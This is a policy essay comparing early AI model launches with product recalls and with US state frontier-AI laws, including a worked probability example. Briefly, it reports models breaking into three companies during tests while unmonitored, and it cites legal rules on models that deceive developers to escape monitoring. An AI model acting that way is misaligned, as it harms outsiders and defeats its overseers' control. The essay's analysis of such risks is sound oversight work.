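When Samsung recalled 2.5 million phones, it needed each owner to return theirs. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once. Launching such a model early is therefore less dangerous than the hardware cases suggest, provided that its faults do their damage gradually and somebody notices them.

A developer can't easily recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help, and can often remove its safeguards with some further training. Samsung's customers had a good reason to return their phones, which might have burned them, but a criminal with a copy of a dangerous model has no reason to give it up. None of the older products was this hard to recall, so anyone judging by those cases would underestimate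 the danger of publishing a dangerous model too soon. Thieves who stole the weights of an unpublished model would create the same problem.

Researchers who find a flaw in a program often publish it because the maker can then repair the program. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the social weaknesses AI can exploit may be far harder, or impossible, to "patch". For example, updating a bank's servers won't stop its customers from trusting a phone call in which AI imitates a familiar voice.

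### Harm before release

An AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as the 2026 break-ins at other companies showed. Most of the older cases understate this danger because the products could do little harm before release. Google Buzz could expose Gmail users' contacts only after Google launched it to them, and a phone that catches fire in a laboratory does little damage.

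Part of the reason is that developers often run models internally without the safeguards they use for the public. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", without naming any (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic has acknowledged that its models were running without the usual safety monitoring when they broke into three companies during tests. Testers can have good reason to switch off some safeguards, since a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do, but they have less reason to switch off monitoring.

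Uber is the best precedent because one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg during a test. An investigator who looked only at the planned launch date of Uber's taxi service would have missed the earlier decision to remove the second operator from its test cars.

This difference also weakens the usual case for delaying a launch. Another three months of testing gives a developer more time to find faults, but it may mean three more months of running the model with fewer safeguards. The delay makes people safer only if the developer can contain the model during testing. Rules for consumer products can miss this danger because, as Maas notes, they don't deal with risks that arise during development.

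### Faults that rivals share

The leading AI developers train their models by similar methods and on much of the same public text, so a company that loses confidence in one model may find the same weakness in the next. By contrast, an airline that lost confidence in the 737 MAX could order from Airbus, whose aircraft did not have MCAS. Many other companies also build products on the leading developers' models. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated instead of isolated.

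Shared faults can make it less likely that any developer has a serious fault, but more likely that all of them do at once. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are unrelated, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one developer has one, but only about one chance in 300 million that all five do. If the five models are so alike that they share every fault, both chances are 2%, and when a fault occurs, nobody has a sound model to switch to.

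The older cases may therefore overstate how often something goes wrong and understate how far it spreads. In Choi and colleagues' model, similar products can also make firms more eager to race. One benefit of similarity is that a developer that finds a fault in its own model has probably found one in its competitors' models too, though it has to be willing to tell them.

### Who gets hurt

Most of the earlier firms hurt their own customers, or their customers' passengers. Samsung's buyers could choose another phone, and airlines could cancel orders. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that for accidents like these, market pressure adds to the effect of liability, but that it gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would probably have no contract with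 the developer.

The older cases are a fair guide to everyday mistakes, such as false answers and badly written code, because users bear much of the harm. The same cases understate the danger of a catastrophe, because they make the market look like a stronger restraint than it is. Herzberg's death is again the closest precedent, since she was not Uber's customer and choosing another company would not have protected her.

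Trout thinks insurance could supply some of the missing restraint. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect a developer's safety work, charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay. To limit this, Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial stake in the others' safety. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not pay for this research.

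### What outsiders can see

AI developers reveal more about their tests than social media companies did. The leading developers usually publish test results with a major model, whereas Facebook published no report on the dangers of live video before it launched Facebook Live. Anyone with an account can also try to make the model misbehave. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of catching a fault early than they had with social media, so launching an AI model early is less dangerous than cases such as Facebook Live suggest.

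The aircraft industry's record understates the risk of launching AI models early, because aircraft makers faced a stronger regulator. The FAA could demand Boeing's data before the 737 MAX carried a passenger, even though it failed to understand MCAS. No American agency has the same authority over a new AI model. Chan also suspects that the tests developers publish "maybe have not been representative" of how they use their models. If a company tests a model with all its safeguards on but runs it internally with some of them off, the published results are little guide to how the model behaves inside the company.

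Greater openness also improves the evidence about haste. The public learned of Boeing's countdown clock only after two crashes, but researchers noticed soon after Grok 4's launch that xAI had released it without a safety report, even though no disaster had drawn attention to the omission. If outsiders can record lapses that do no harm, the history of AI will be less skewed toward disasters than the history of aircraft.

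### What the state laws require

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. Social networks needed no such approval, and the Federal Trade Commission acted on Google Buzz only after the service had exposed people's contacts. The American state laws on frontier AI fall between these two approaches, but closer to the second. They require developers to describe their precautions and keep to them, but don't require an official to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

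| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| **Approval of each model before release** | No | No | No |

According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, summarizing its tests for catastrophic risk and any part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary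 of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This last duty covers some of the danger that arises before release.

The company may publish the report when it releases the model, so nobody outside the company has time to act on it before the release. It may also remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed.

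California's law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework requires a particular test and the company skips it to catch up with a rival, the state's attorney general can sue. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since a broken promise can now cost them money. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, although it gave other reasons.

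The fine is at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for being classed as large, takes in that much in under 18 hours. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may deter a developer more than the fine.

The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is also narrow. These generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They might not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

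Employees' warnings get more protection. A large developer must let staff who work on these risks report a serious danger anonymously, and must normally share the reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. Directors would find it harder to claim they were unaware of a warning like those at Boeing or OpenAI, though nobody would have to act on it.

New York's law is similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement, unlike a safety licence, does not screen out dangerous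 models. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

Illinois has a similar filing rule (DLA Piper, 2026). The state's emergency management agency will administer the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts with the California and New York laws. The audits start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

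According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a draft of the state's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out this requirement.

An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test its framework required, a lapse that outsiders usually can't see. But a developer that releases a model every two months would release six between annual audits. An annual audit therefore can't find the fault before the launch, though it can make a company expect to get caught.

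All three laws also depend on a definition that may become outdated. Maas gives the example of American export controls from the 1990s, which set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for advances in the technology. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could similarly miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power. California requires a yearly review of its definitions for this reason, though the legislature would have to adopt any changes.

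### A lawsuit that seeks a halt

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

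The plaintiffs want an order to stop, which the state laws don't provide. An order against all five companies would also remove each one's fear that the other four would carry on, though developers elsewhere still could. The plaintiffs have a hard case to make because California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and the worst harm here lies in the future. A judge would also have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice, even though the legislature recently regulated it without banning it.

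AI executives' public warnings show that their companies knew of a possible danger, as internal documents did in the Pinto and Boeing cases. But Ford and Boeing did not tell the public about their worries. If courts punish companies for such warnings, executives who are worried about a model may keep quiet.

### From precedents to a particular launch

Suppose a developer releases a model and outsiders want to know whether it cut an important check. They estimate a 30% chance that it did, based on the older cases. They learn that a rival released a model shortly before this one came out. Later, a reporter obtains an internal order for the testers to hurry.

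The more common a piece of evidence is among launches where the firm skipped a check, compared with other launches, the more it should raise the estimated probability that a check was skipped. In an invented example of 1,000 launches, suppose that a release soon after a rival's is 1.5 times as likely when the firm skipped a check, and an order to hurry testers is ten times as likely.

| | Firm cut a check | Firm did not | Chance that it cut one |
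|---|---|---|---|
| **All launches** | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| **Soon after a rival's release** | 180 | 280 | 39% |
| **Also an order to hurry testers** | 90 | 14 | 87% |

In the second row, 60% of the firms that dropped a check launched soon after a rival, compared with 40% of the firms that did not drop one. In the third row, 50% of the remaining firms that dropped a check had ordered their testers to hurry, compared with 5% of the remaining firms that did not drop one.

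The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, or 39%, and multiplying by ten gives 45 to 7, or 87%.

The last step assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether the firm cut any checks. For example, it assumes that among firms that cut none, those that launched soon after a rival are no more likely than the rest to have hurried their testers. This may well be false. A rival's release could lead a careful manager to tell the testers to work late but still finish every test. If 10% rather than 5% of the careful firms that launched soon after a rival gave such an order, the third row would have 28 firms instead of 14, and the answer would fall to 76%.

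The written order to hurry safety testers is still much stronger evidence than the launch's timing. The order alone would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%, whereas the timing raises it only to 39%. Frontier developers release models so often that many careful launches come soon after a rival's, but few come with such an order.

Direct evidence also outweighs precedent because it is about the firm in question. Boeing's record can suggest how often companies under pressure cut checks, but it doesn't show what another company did last month. People who read the older cases differently might start with a 10% or a 50% probability that the company cut a check. The timing and the order would raise those estimates to 63% and 94%, which are still far apart. A record that the company had cancelled a planned test might be 100 times as likely if it had cut a check as if it had not. That record alone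 would raise the starting estimates to 92% and 99%, and the disagreement about the precedents would hardly matter.

Alexander's question about what would make someone less suspicious also applies to critics of AI companies. Suppose that, instead of the order to hurry, the evidence were a report from outside evaluators with access to the company's records, saying that it had completed every planned test. If such a report were only a tenth as likely when a firm had skipped a check as when it hadn't, it would lower the estimated probability of a skipped check from 39% to 6%, even though the model came out just after a rival's.
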